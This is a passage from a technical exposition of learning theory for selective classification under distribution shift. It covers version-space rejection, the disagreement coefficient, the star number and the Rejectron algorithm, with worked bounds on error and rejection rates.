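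The learner can decide whether to reject a point x without listing V. It adds x to the training set with the label opposite to h(x) and runs ERM. If some classifier in C fits all n + 1 labels, the learner rejects x. For linear classifiers, this means testing whether a hyperplane can separate two sets of points, which standard methods do efficiently.

No learner that guarantees zero errors can accept more points. Suppose a learner accepts some x in DIS(V) and labels it 1. V also contains a classifier that agrees with all the training labels but labels x as 0. If that classifier were f, the learner would have seen the same data and made the same choice, which would be wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this argument applies even when P = Q, since P may give x a small positive probability. If the strategy rejects too many points, the cause is the demand for zero errors.

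### Functions that equal 1 on at most one point

Let X be the interval [0, 1], and let C consist of the function that is 0 everywhere and, for each point c in X, the function that is 1 at c and 0 elsewhere. A single point can receive either label, but no member of C labels two points 1, so the VC dimension is 1. Let P be uniform and let f be 0 everywhere.

All n training labels are then 0. V contains the zero function and the one-point function of every c outside the training sample. At any unseen point x, the zero function and the one-point function of x disagree. The strategy therefore accepts only the training points, so it rejects a fresh point from P with probability 1, however large n is.

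Ordinary learning is trivial here because every member of C differs from f on at most one point and so has zero error on P. But the training labels do not rule out that f equals 1 at some unseen point, and Q may put all its weight on that point.

The same problem appears in a milder form when C is finite. If C has N members, it has 2^N subsets, so there are at most 2^N possible version spaces and disagreement regions. Replacing N with 2^N in the earlier count of rules shows that n ≥ (1/ε)(N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) training points are enough for a rejection rate of at most ε. With N = 1,000, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is about 69,600 points, whereas 991 are enough for every member of V to have an error rate of at most 1%. El-Yaniv and Wiener use one-point functions on a finite set to show that the number of points must grow in proportion to N in the worst case.

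The strategy can fail in the same way with linear classifiers. El-Yaniv and Wiener place P on two circular arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, with f a line running between them. For any unseen point x, slightly shifting the tangent to the arc at x gives a line that separates x from all training points on the same arc and still classifies every training point correctly. The strategy therefore rejects every unseen point, although half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3.

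### A union of too many disagreements

A point x lies in DIS(V) exactly when some h in V differs from f at x. The rejected region is therefore a union,

DIS(V) = the union, over all h in V, of the sets {x : h(x) ≠ f(x)}.

The sets in the union belong to a family with the same growth function as C, and the set for h contains no training point if h is in V. The bounds for rules that reject no training point therefore show that each of these sets has probability at most of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. But the union can have much higher probability than any single set, as with one-point functions, where the union has probability 1 although each set has probability zero.

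To apply the random-split lemma to the union, we need a family G that contains every region the strategy might reject. For one-point functions, G must contain the complement of every nonempty set of at most n points, since any such set could be the training sample. On 2n points, these complements produce at least 2^(2n−1) − 1 rejection patterns. The lemma's bound is then about 2^(2n−1) · 2^(−εn), which is useless for every ε up to 1. More training data doesn't help, because the number of points that G can shatter grows with n. If we allow training samples of every size, the VC dimension of G is infinite and Sauer's lemma gives no bound. El-Yaniv and Wiener note more generally that the complexity of h depends only on C, but the complexity of S usually depends on the sample size too. Rejectron avoids the problem by limiting how many disagreements enter the union.

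### The smallest training subset that fixes the version space

For some combinations of C, P and f, the union stays small even without a limit on the number of disagreements. Much of the theory comes from active learning, in which a learner chooses which points to have labelled. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's 1994 algorithm requests a label only when classifiers in the current version space disagree on the point. The probability that it requests a label for the next point is therefore the rejection rate of the version-space strategy.

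El-Yaniv and Wiener define the version space compression set as the smallest subset of the training examples that gives the same version space as the whole sample. Let t be its size. In the earlier interval example, the negatives at 2 and 9 and the positives at 4 and 6 determine V, so t = 4. For one-point functions with n distinct training points, all labelled 0, t = n, because leaving out any example lets the function that is 1 only at that point back into the version space.

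The symmetry argument for intervals extends to every class. We draw n + 1 points from P and treat one of them as the fresh point. If the version space of the other n points disagrees on it, its label eliminates at least one classifier consistent with those n points. Every subset that gives the same version space as all n + 1 points must therefore include it. If the smallest such subset has t points, at most t of the n + 1 points have this property, and each point is equally likely to be the fresh one. The expected rejection rate is therefore at most the expected value of t for n + 1 points, divided by n + 1.

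Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, also give a bound that holds with high probability. They use an argument that Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986. Fix a size t, and consider the disagreement region that each subset of t training examples would produce on its own. That region depends only on those t examples, so the other n − t points are independent of it. If the region has probability above ε, they all miss it with probability at most e^(−ε(n−t)). There are C(n,t) subsets, which is at most (en/t)^t. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever t or fewer examples fix V,

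rej_P(S) ≤ [t ln(en/t) + ln(1/δ)] / (n − t).

The bound thus comes from counting subsets of the training sample instead of rejection patterns. With t = 4, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.38%. Wiener and colleagues obtain a weaker bound that doesn't require fixing t before seeing the data, [10t ln(en/t) + 4 ln(2/δ)]/n, which is 3.7% here. A learner can compute this weaker bound from the labelled sample, and any subset that determines V gives a valid, though possibly larger, value for t.

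El-Yaniv and Wiener's original bound instead used the VC dimension of all the regions that t examples can produce. For half-spaces in ten dimensions and t = 100, their upper limit on that dimension exceeds 10^14. With the subset count, about 77,000 training points are enough to guarantee a rejection rate of 1% with 95% confidence for the same t.

For half-spaces under a Gaussian distribution, t is small. Only training points at the corners of the convex hull of the positives, or of the negatives, can help determine V, and a Gaussian sample has few such corners. On the two arcs, by contrast, every training point is a corner and t = n. For half-spaces in k dimensions and a mixture of finitely many Gaussians with full-rank diagonal covariance matrices, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that t is at most c(ln n)^(k−1) with probability at least 95%, where the constant c depends on k and the number of Gaussians.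 For a single Gaussian, the diagonal condition is not a restriction, because a linear change of coordinates makes the covariance diagonal and maps half-spaces to half-spaces.

The rejection rate is then of order (ln n)^k/n. In two dimensions this falls almost as fast as 1/n. In ten dimensions with a million training points, (ln n)^9 is about 18 billion, so the bound is useless unless c is tiny. The exponent has to grow with k to some extent, because El-Yaniv and Wiener later found a distribution of this type on which the algorithm of Cohn and colleagues requests at least on the order of (ln n)^((k−1)/2) labels.

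### The disagreement coefficient

Steve Hanneke's disagreement coefficient, from 2007, compares the size of the union directly with the size of its parts. For r > 0, let B(f, r) be the set of classifiers in C that differ from f with probability at most r under P. The coefficient θ(r₀) is the supremum, over all r > r₀, of

Pr[x ∈ DIS(B(f, r))] / r,

or 1 if that is larger.

Let ε be the earlier bound on the rejection rate on P for rules that reject no training point, computed with the growth function of C. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in V has an error rate of at most ε on P. V then lies inside B(f, ε), so rej_P(S) ≤ θ(ε) · ε.

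For thresholds, each classifier in B(f, r) has its cut-off within probability r of the true one, on either side. These classifiers therefore disagree on a region of probability at most 2r, so θ is at most 2. For one-point functions under a uniform P, B(f, r) is all of C for every r, so θ is 1/r₀ and the bound on the rejection rate is 1.

Hanneke also calculated θ for half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin, with P uniform on a sphere around the origin in k dimensions. Wiener and colleagues report that θ(r₀) is within a factor of 4 of the smaller of π√k and 1/r₀. The same holds for a standard Gaussian, because whether a point lies in one of these half-spaces depends only on its direction, which is uniform. For k = 10, the VC dimension is 10 and θ is at most about 40. With a million training points and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.039% and the rejection rate is at most 1.5%. With 10,000 training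 points, θε exceeds 1, so the bound doesn't limit the rejection rate.

For half-spaces in general, Hanneke showed that θ(r₀) · r₀ tends to zero with r₀ whenever P has a density. The rejection rate then tends to zero as n grows, but the result does not bound how quickly. The two arcs do not contradict this result, because a distribution concentrated on curves has no density in the plane. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extends the use of θ to noisy labels.

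A learner can compute t from the training sample, but not the coefficient θ, which depends on P and the unknown f. Wiener and colleagues prove that high-probability bounds on t and the values of θ bound each other to within a factor of d, ignoring logarithmic factors. According to *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020), bounds based on t are sometimes tighter than those based on θ.

### The star number

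Both t and θ can vary with P and f. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) defines the star number s, which depends only on C. It is the largest number of points x₁, …, x_s for which C contains classifiers h₀, h₁, …, h_s such that each h_i with i ≥ 1 differs from h₀ at x_i and at none of the other points. If there is no largest number, s is infinite. Any shattered set has this property, so s is at least d.

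The smallest subset that fixes V is such a set of points, with f as h₀. If we drop one example from it, the version space grows, so some member of C agrees with f on the rest of the subset and differs from f on the dropped example. So t ≤ s for every training sample, and the expected rejection rate is at most s/(n + 1) for every P and f. Intervals of width at least 0.05 on [0, 1] have a star number between 40 and 42, by Hanneke and Yang's calculation. With 10,000 training points, the expected rejection rate for this class is at most 0.42%, and the rate is at most 2.8% with 95% confidence.

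The dependence on s is unavoidable. Take s points as in the definition with f = h₀, and suppose 2 ≤ s ≤ n. As in the earlier example with rare points, let P give probability 1/n to each of s − 1 of them and the remaining probability to the last one. If the training sample misses a rare point x_i, then h_i fits all the training labels but differs from f at x_i, so the strategy rejects x_i. By the same calculation as before, the expected rejection rate is at least about 0.37(s − 1)/n. If s is infinite, let P be uniform over N such points, with N much larger than n. The strategy then rejects at least a fraction 1 − n/N of P. The star number therefore plays roughly the same role in zero-error learning as the VC dimension does in ordinary learning.

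The table gives all three quantities for several classes, assuming distinct training points.

| Class | d | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 | At most 2 |
| One-point functions | 1 | Infinite | 1 if the sample contains a positive, otherwise n |
| Intervals of width at least 0.05 on [0, 1] | 2 | 40 to 42 | At most 42 |
| All intervals | 2 | Infinite | At most 4 if the sample contains a positive, otherwise n |
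| Half-planes | 3 | Infinite | Of order ln n at most under a Gaussian, n on the two arcs |

Hanneke and Yang show that the largest value of t over all data sets and the largest value of θ over all distributions both equal the star number s. If s is infinite, no useful guarantee can hold for all P at once, but one may still hold for a particular P.

### Rectangles and Kivinen's lower bound

Kivinen (1990), in *Reliable and Useful Learning with Uniform Probability Distributions*, studied Rivest and Sloan's zero-error learners under a uniform P. Goldwasser and colleagues attribute the exponential bound for rectangles to this work, which they learned of through a 2019 paper by Hopkins and others. In the thesis *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, Kivinen (1992) instead reports that no finite sample size is enough for rectangles and that the number of examples "remains high" under a uniform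 distribution. The thesis abstract gives no exponential rate for the uniform case.

We can check both claims with the version-space strategy, since no zero-error learner rejects less. If rectangles in [0, 1]^k can be arbitrarily small, a learner whose training labels are all 0 must reject every unseen point, as with intervals. This happens for every finite n if f is the empty rectangle, even with k = 1 and a uniform P. An exponential bound therefore does not hold for unrestricted rectangles in continuous space.

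On the grid {0, 1}^k, where each point consists of k yes/no features, the exponential bound is correct. A rectangle fixes the values of some features and leaves the others free, so a rectangle that fixes all k features contains a single point. If f is 0 everywhere and P is uniform, the learner rejects at least a fraction 1 − n/2^k of points. With 20 features, it needs at least 524,288 training points to reject at most half of P. But the grid has only 3^20 + 1 rectangles, including the empty one, so about 2,500 training points are enough for every rectangle that fits the training labels to have an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

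Kivinen also shows that the required sample size is not polynomial in the number of features for monotone monomials, rules that label a point 1 if every feature on a given list is present and 0 otherwise. This is because the star number s is large for this class. With 20 features, there are 184,756 points with exactly ten features present. For each of these points, some monomial labels it 1 and the others 0. The monomial that requires all 20 features labels them all 0, so s is at least 184,756.

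For rectangles, t can be bounded with high probability independently of n if the learner knows that f is not too small. Wiener and colleagues assume that the k coordinates are independent with continuous distributions, and restrict C to rectangles of probability at least λ under P. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, t is at most (8k/λ) ln(8k/δ). For k = 2, λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this bound is about 923. With a million training points, the subset count then bounds the rejection rate at 0.74% with 90% confidence.

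## Rejectron: a limited number of disagreements against any test set

The version-space strategy rejects every point on which some consistent classifier disagrees with h, and together these disagreements can cover all of P. But most of them could cause few errors on a particular test set. If a consistent classifier c differs from h on only three of 10,000 test points, accepting those points causes at most three errors even if c is the true function. Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, uses the unlabelled test set to find the few disagreements that could cause many errors, and rejects only those.

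### The algorithm

Rejectron takes n labelled training points, n unlabelled test points and a number ε between 0 and 1, the share of errors that the user will tolerate on the test set.

1. Run ERM on the training points to obtain h. At this stage, accept every point of X.
2. Among the classifiers in C that agree with h on all training points, find one that differs from h on as many accepted test points as possible. Call it c₁ in round 1, c₂ in round 2, and so on.
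3. If it differs from h on at most εn accepted test points, discard it and stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every point of X on which it differs from h, and return to step 2.

If the algorithm completes T rounds before it stops, the accepted set is

S = {x : h(x) = c₁(x) = … = c_T(x)}.

S may be infinite, but the learner never has to list it. It stores h and the T comparison classifiers, and it accepts a new point if all T + 1 of them give the same label. In each round, it updates which test points it still accepts by evaluating c_t at most n times.

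Rejecting every point where h and c_t disagree discards some correct labels. At each such point, one of the two is right, and it may well be h. We can't tell which from the training labels, because both classifiers fit all of them.

### One ERM call per round

Step 2 looks like a new kind of search problem, but a single call to ERM solves it. Goldwasser and colleagues give each classifier c in C the score

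s_t(c) = (share of test points that are accepted and on which c and h differ) − Λ × (share of training points on which c and h differ),

with Λ = n + 1. A single disagreement on the training points lowers the score by (n + 1)/n, while disagreements on test points can raise it by at most 1. Any classifier that differs from h on a training point therefore has a negative score. Since h itself scores zero, a classifier with the highest score agrees with h on the whole training sample.

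To find it, the learner builds an artificial data set with n + 1 copies of each training point, labelled by h, and one copy of each accepted test point, given the opposite label to h's. Let a be the number of accepted test points, and suppose c differs from h on u training points and v accepted test points. Then c makes (n + 1)u errors on the copies of training points and a − v errors on the copies of accepted test points. The total is a − (v − (n + 1)u), which equals a − n·s_t(c), so the classifier with the fewest errors on the artificial data has the highest score.

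With n = 10,000, the artificial data set has about 100 million entries, but at most 20,000 are distinct, so a solver that accepts weights can run without the copies. For ε = 0.1, the algorithm calls the solver at most eleven times, including the call that produces h and the call whose result makes the algorithm stop.

Each call may take a long time, however. When ERM computes h, some classifier in C fits all the labels, but usually none fits the artificial data, because the learner has flipped the labels of the test points. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, a thesis by one of the inventors of Rejectron, notes that linear programming can learn a half-space efficiently when one fits the data, but that with arbitrary labels even doing slightly better than guessing is intractable. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and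 Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, point out that ERM is NP-hard for very simple classes, and that Rejectron relies on it even when P is as regular as a Gaussian. The results below therefore establish how much data is enough, but they settle the computing time only for classes with a fast ERM algorithm.

### Two small runs

The version-space strategy failed for one-point functions on [0, 1]. Let the 1,000 training points all have label 0, and suppose ERM returns the zero function as h. The test set contains 300 copies of a point q and 700 other distinct points, and none of them is in the training sample. Let ε = 0.1.

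In round 1, the artificial data set has 1,001 copies of each training point, labeled 0, and 1,000 test points, labeled 1. The candidates make the following numbers of errors.

| Candidate | Errors on the artificial data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero function | 1,000 | 0 |
| Function that is 1 at q | 700 | 0.3 |
| Function that is 1 at another test point | 999 | 0.001 |
| Function that is 1 at a training point | 2,001 | −1.001 |

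ERM returns the function that is 1 at q. Its score of 0.3 exceeds ε, so the learner rejects q. In round 2, the best candidate differs from h on one of the 700 remaining test points and scores 0.001, so the learner stops. It labels every point except q as 0. If f equals 1 at one of the 700 accepted test points, the learner makes one error in 1,000, and otherwise it makes none. When P is continuous, a fresh point from P equals q with probability zero, so the rejection rate on P is zero.

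An adversary can cause errors or rejections here, depending on how many copies of each point the test set contains. With 100 copies each of three points, every score is exactly 0.1, so the learner accepts all three, and if f equals 1 at one of them, the error rate is 10%. With 101 copies of each, the learner rejects all three. A test set of 1,000 can hold 101 copies each of at most nine points. An adversary who knows the honest sample z can choose all nine from z, which raises the rejection rate on z to 0.9%. Copies of a training point cause no rejections, because no candidate may differ from h there.

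Suppose Rejectron runs with ε = 0.1 on the earlier example, where 1,000 training points take only the values 1, 2, 9 and 11 (negative) and 4, 5 and 6 (positive). Let h be the interval [3, 7]. Of 1,000 test points, 200 are at 2.5, 150 are at 8, 20 are at 3.5, and the rest lie outside the two gaps between negative and positive training points. Among the intervals that fit the training labels, [2.5, 8] differs from h on the most test points, 350. Rejectron therefore rejects the points from 2.5 up to 3 and those above 7 up to 8. On the test points that remain, no interval that fits the training labels differs from h on more than the 20 at 3.5, so Rejectron stops and labels those points 1. If f begins at 4, these labels are wrong and the error rate is 2%. The version-space strategy would have rejected every point in both gaps.

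When all training points are negative and h is an empty interval, Rejectron behaves much like the region rule. In each round it finds the gap with the most test points and rejects a stretch that contains them all. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, each such gap holds at least eleven test points, so the algorithm completes at most 90 rounds, the same limit we found for the region rule.

### Rounds, training points and errors

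The guarantee rests on three facts about Rejectron, and none of them involves probability.

The algorithm completes fewer than 1/ε rounds. Each completed round rejects more than εn previously accepted test points, and rejected points stay rejected, so T rounds reject more than Tεn different points. There are only n test points, so T < 1/ε.

The learner rejects no training point, because each c_t agrees with h on the whole training sample.

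When the algorithm stops, h mislabels at most εn accepted test points. The true function f belongs to C and agrees with h on every training point, so f was itself a candidate in the last round. If h and f had differed on more than εn accepted test points, the best candidate would have differed from h on at least as many, and the algorithm would have continued. The learner never has to find out which candidate is f. (The appendix proof in *Beyond Perturbations* prints s_t(h) at this step, a score that is always zero. The argument needs s_t(f), as the proof sketch in the main text has it.)

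Many implementations will replace exact ERM with a heuristic. Even then, a comparison classifier in C with a score above ε agrees with h on all training points, because its score is positive. The limit on rounds, the acceptance of all training points and the bound on rejections that we derive below therefore hold for any solver that returns members of C, as long as h fits the training labels. The error guarantee depends on the solver, because the algorithm may stop while f still has a high score. If the solver always comes within γ of the best score, the selective error on the test set is at most ε + γ.

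### Counting the rejection patterns

Since Rejectron accepts the whole training sample, the random-split lemma bounds its rejections on the honest sample z once we know how many rejection patterns it can produce. Let T now be a fixed upper limit on the number of rounds. If the algorithm stops sooner, we fill the empty places with copies of h, which doesn't change S. Every set that Rejectron can reject then belongs to the family of sets

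{x : h, c₁, …, c_T do not all give x the same label},

where h and the c's range over all of C. We can describe this family before drawing any data, as the lemma requires.

On 2n points, the labellings by h, c₁, …, c_T determine the rejection pattern, because the learner rejects a point exactly when those T + 1 labels are not all equal. By Sauer's lemma, in the shorthand form that Goldwasser and colleagues use, each classifier produces at most (2n)^d labellings. The family therefore has at most

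(2n)^(d(T+1))

rejection patterns. We have to count the choices of h as well, because h depends on the training sample. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and T = 9, the count is about 2^1,429. This is a huge number, but small compared with the 2^20,000 strings of zeros and ones on the same points. Without a limit on T, as in the version-space strategy, the exponent would have no limit either.

The random-split lemma now gives the following result. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample and z, every choice of h, c₁, …, c_T in C whose set S contains the whole training sample rejects at most a fraction

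(1/n) [d(T + 1) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)]

of z. Each additional comparison classifier adds d log₂(2n) points to the number of rejections that the bound allows, or about 143 points in the example.

For a finite class with N members, we can replace (2n)^d by N, so log₂ N replaces d log₂(2n). This matches the sample size in *Learning When to Stop*, which runs Rejectron at every time step of an imitation task. For a rejection rate of γ, the algorithm needs on the order of (ln N)/γ² recorded runs, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of candidate rules for choosing an action.

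### Why not use the VC dimension of the rejected sets?

Applying Sauer's lemma to the VC dimension D of this family would give a weaker bound. To bound D, let k = T + 1 and suppose the family shatters m points. It then produces 2^m patterns on them, but k classifiers can produce at most (em/d)^(dk). Since 2^m exceeds (em/d)^(dk) when m ≥ 2dk log₂(3k), D must be less than 2dk log₂(3k). Blumer and colleagues proved this limit for unions of k sets, and the same counting argument works here. *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) explains that the logarithm is unavoidable for unions of half-spaces.

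With d = 10 and k = 10, the limit on D is 981, although the ten classifiers have a combined exponent dk of only 100. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Sauer's lemma in the form (em/D)^D, with D = 981, bounds the rejection rate on z at 57%, while the direct count bounds it at 14%. For n = 100,000, the two bounds are 8.9% and 1.8%.

The factor log k in D is necessary for many classes. Blumer and colleagues asked in 1989 whether their upper bound was tight in geometric cases, and according to *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems* (2025), it took thirty years to answer this for half-spaces. *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (2018) proves that unions of k half-spaces in p dimensions can have a VC dimension of order pk log k. This applies to Rejectron too, because when h labels every point in a list 0, the rejected points are those that lie in a union of T half-spaces.

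The direct count avoids the logarithm because the number of patterns on a list of m points grows only like m^(dk) once m is much larger than D. *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* notes this for half-spaces, where the exponent is of order pk, without the logarithm. Sauer's lemma uses only D, so its bound grows like m^D. D includes the logarithm because it is the size of the largest set that the family shatters, about dk log k points. On so few points, each classifier produces roughly k^d labellings, up to logarithmic factors, and k classifiers together can produce enough patterns to shatter the set.

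Some classes don't have the extra factor. For classes of VC dimension 1, *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems* reports that unions of k members have VC dimension at most k. With one-point functions, Rejectron's rejected set contains at most T + 1 points, so the class of possible rejected sets has VC dimension at most T + 1.

### The trade-off between errors and rejections

To express the rejection bound in terms of ε, Goldwasser and colleagues note that T ≤ 1/ε and therefore T + 1 ≤ 2/ε. Their guarantee has two parts. For every training sample and every submitted test set, the selective error on the test set is at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample and z, the rejection rate on z is at most

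(1/n) [(2d/ε) log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)],

again for every submitted test set.

Apart from the small δ term, the product of the two limits is fixed at (2d/n) log₂(2n). If the user halves ε, the algorithm can complete twice as many rounds and the rejection bound doubles. To make the two limits equal, we set

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂(2n)) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

The square-root term of ε* is smaller than ε*, so substituting it for ε in the rejection bound can only increase the bound, and the result is exactly ε*. When ε = ε*, the selective error and the rejection rate on z are therefore both at most ε*.

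For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the balanced rate ε* is about 17% at n = 10,000 and 5.9% at n = 100,000. A user who can tolerate 20% errors at n = 100,000 can reduce the rejection bound to about 1.8%. By the formula, bringing both rates down to 1% takes about 4.6 million training points and as many test points. By comparison, about 28,300 training points were enough for a rejection rate of 1% on P when a rule from a family of VC dimension 10 accepted the whole training sample. Rejectron needs many more because its family of rules grows as ε shrinks. The number of comparison classifiers is of order 1/ε, so the rejection bound is of order d/(nε), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound falls below ε only when n is of order d/ε².

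Bounding T + 1 by 2/ε is convenient but loose. Since T is strictly less than 1/ε, T + 1 is at most 1/ε rounded up. When 1/ε is a whole number, using this value instead of 2/ε halves the part of the bound that depends on d. The table compares the two versions for d = 10 and δ = 0.05.

| ε (limit on test errors) | Most completed rounds | n = 10,000, with 2/ε | n = 10,000, exact rounds | n = 100,000, with 2/ε | n = 100,000, exact rounds |
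|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | No bound | 71.5% | 17.6% | 8.8% |
| 5% | 19 | 57.2% | 28.6% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 28.6% | 14.3% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 4 | 14.3% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 1 | 5.8% | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

Using Sauer's sum instead of (2n)^d lowers the bounds further. At n = 10,000, setting ε = 1/9 then limits the selective error to 11.1% and the rejection rate to 10.9%, compared with 17% for both under the original formula.

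A learner can also use the number of rounds the algorithm actually completes to bound the rejection rate. For ε = 0.1, there are nine possible values of T above zero. If we allow a failure probability of δ/9 for each, all nine bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. If the algorithm stops after one completed round at n = 10,000, the rejection rate on z is at most 2.9%, compared with the 14.3% we could have guaranteed before running it.

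The bound is still far from tight in simple cases. For one-point functions with n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and a continuous P, the exact-rounds version allows a rejection rate of about 11%. But the rejected set has at most ten points, each occurring at most once in z, so the actual rate can't exceed 1%.

### Why the bound holds for every test set

The bound holds even though the transductive adversary knows z when choosing the submitted test set x̃. Whatever x̃ contains, Rejectron returns a set that belongs to the family we counted and accepts the whole training sample. Whether any such set rejects too much of z depends only on the training sample and z, not on x̃. A set that rejects too much exists with probability at most δ, and only then can the adversary succeed.

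A proof that treated each test set separately would show only that any particular x̃, fixed in advance, rarely leads to many rejections. The adversary could still look at z and pick one of the rare exceptions. The bound on errors avoids this problem because it holds for every x̃ without exception.

The three facts also show that an adversary must change many test points to force many rejections. Each completed round uses up more than εn test points on which h and c_t differ. Few of these can be unchanged points of z, because h and c_t both fit the training sample, and two classifiers that do so rarely differ on many fresh points from P. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound with T = 1 and a failure probability of 2.5% limits the disagreement between h and c_t to 0.36% of z.

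Suppose the adversary alters 20% of the points and the learner sets ε = 5%. Each completed round then newly rejects altered points that make up more than 4.64% of the test set, so there are at most four rounds instead of nineteen. If we allow another 2.5% failure probability for the bound with T = 4, the rejection rate on z is at most 0.9%, compared with 3.5% for an adversary who may alter everything. On the submitted test set, the rejection rate can be up to 20 percentage points higher, because the learner may reject all the altered points. If nobody alters the honest sample, no candidate differs from h on more than 0.36% of it, and Rejectron stops in the first round without rejecting anything.

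Goldwasser and colleagues also allow the adversary to add any number of training examples, provided that the labels are correct and the original n points from P remain. The extra examples can remove other classifiers from the version space but never f, so f is still a candidate in every round. The learner accepts all the training points, including the original n, so the pattern count and the rejection bound stay the same. The only change to the algorithm is that Λ must exceed the size of the enlarged training sample.

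## Future samples, rejections on Q, and lower bounds

Rejectron's transductive guarantee covers the test set the learner received and the honest sample it came from. A user may also want to apply the finished selective classifier to new points. For example, an image filter that chose S from Monday's uploads may have to screen Tuesday's images as they arrive. If both days' images are independent draws from the same distribution Q, the user needs to know how often h|S will mislabel a new point from Q and how often it will reject a new point from P. These are the two rates in the definition of PQ learning.

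Rejectron mislabels at most a fraction ε of the test points it received, but this alone does not limit its errors on new points. It chose S after seeing the test points, so S may exclude most of those that h mislabels and still contain many other points that h mislabels. The same problem arose for rejections, where accepting the whole training sample did not by itself imply a low rejection rate on P. Bounding each rate therefore requires a separate counting argument.

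### One count for each sample

For rejections, the earlier work is nearly enough. Rejectron accepts the whole training sample, and its rejected set comes from a family with at most (2n)^(d(T+1)) rejection patterns on 2n points, where T is an upper limit on the number of completed rounds. The bound of Blumer and colleagues on the true rejection rate then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

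rej_P(S) ≤ (2/n) [d(T + 1) log₂(2n) + log₂(2/δ)]

for every submitted test set. The logarithms have base 2 because the failure probability in that bound is a power of 2. Goldwasser and colleagues state the result correctly, but their printed proof switches to natural logarithms, which would make the limit about 31% too low. For d = 10, n = 100,000, T = 9 and a failure probability of 2.5%, the correct limit is 3.5%, and natural logarithms would give 2.4%.

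For errors, we count the possible sets of accepted mistakes,

{x : h(x) ≠ f(x) and h(x) = c₁(x) = … = c_T(x)}.

The true function f is fixed from the start. We can also hold h fixed, because it depends only on the training sample, which is independent of the test points. The only remaining randomness is then in the test points. The comparison classifiers do depend on the test points, so we count every choice of them, which gives at most (2n)^(dT) patterns on 2n points. We couldn't hold h fixed for rejections, because the randomness there comes from the training sample.

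The test sample may contain some accepted mistakes, so we need a bound that allows for a sample rate above zero. Let p be the selective error on Q, let p̂ be its share in the test sample, and let L = dT ln(2n) + ln(8/δ), now with natural logarithms. By the relative-deviation bound introduced earlier, p − p̂ ≤ 2√(pL/n) with probability at least 1 − δ for every choice of comparison classifiers. If p is more than twice p̂, then p − p̂ is more than p/2, and the inequality gives p < 16L/n. Since p̂ is at most ε,

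err_Q(h|S) ≤ max(2ε, 16L/n).

T is at most 1/ε, so the second term is no larger than the first whenever ε ≥ √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(8/δ)/n. The selective error on Q is then at most 2ε.

These arguments also apply when an adversary chooses Q after seeing the training sample, because the bound on errors treats that sample as fixed and the bound on rejections holds for all test sets at once. The test points must still be independent draws from Q, since otherwise they carry no reliable information about future points.

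### The guarantee for future points

Allowing each bound a failure probability of δ/2, Goldwasser and colleagues run Rejectron with

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the rejection rate on P is then at most ε*, and the selective error on Q is at most 2ε*.

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 9.9%, so the selective error can be as high as 19.9%. PQ learning limits the sum of the two, which is at most 29.8% here. In the transductive setting, the same values of d, n and δ gave 5.9% for each rate. By this formula, a total below 1% requires about 140 million training points and as many test points.

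Much of the 9.9% comes from simplifications in the formula. Goldwasser and colleagues replace log₂ r with 2 ln r to write both rates with natural logarithms, although log₂ r is only about 1.44 ln r. They also replace T + 1 with the looser 2/ε. The base-2 formula above gave only 3.5% for ε = 10% and T = 9, with an error limit of 20%.

The equal mixture of P and Q used earlier also extends to several test distributions. For k of them, the mixture has k + 1 parts, and Goldwasser and colleagues divide the target for the total by k + 1. Since ε* shrinks only like 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, the smaller target requires about (k + 1)² times as many points. A classifier for scans from four new hospitals would need about 25 times as many points as one for a single Q with the same target, though it would also have a guarantee on its errors on P.

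### Separate numbers of labelled and unlabelled points

Unlabelled points are often easier to get than labelled ones, so there is no need to collect the same number of each. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) allows for this by defining PQ learning with separate sample sizes for training and testing. The definition also sets separate targets for errors and rejections.

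The two counts above also apply when the number of labelled training points, n, differs from the number of unlabelled test points, m. Each completed round still rejects more than a fraction ε of the test points, so the limit on rounds does not change. The rejection bound depends on n and the number of rounds, but not on m. The error bound uses m in place of n. The table gives both bounds for n = 100,000, d = 10 and δ = 0.05. We solved the relative-deviation inequality for p instead of using the simpler limit of 2ε.

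| ε | Rejection rate on P | Selective error on Q, m = 100,000 | m = 1,000,000 | m = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 19.2% | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 8.0% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 17.6% | 27.8% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

With 100,000 test points, lowering ε from 5% to 2% raises the error bound. The algorithm may then complete up to 49 rounds instead of 19, and S can fit the test sample much more closely than it fits Q. With ten million test points, this effect is small and the error bound is close to ε. But adding unlabelled points doesn't reduce the rejection bound in a given row, because that bound depends on the training sample.

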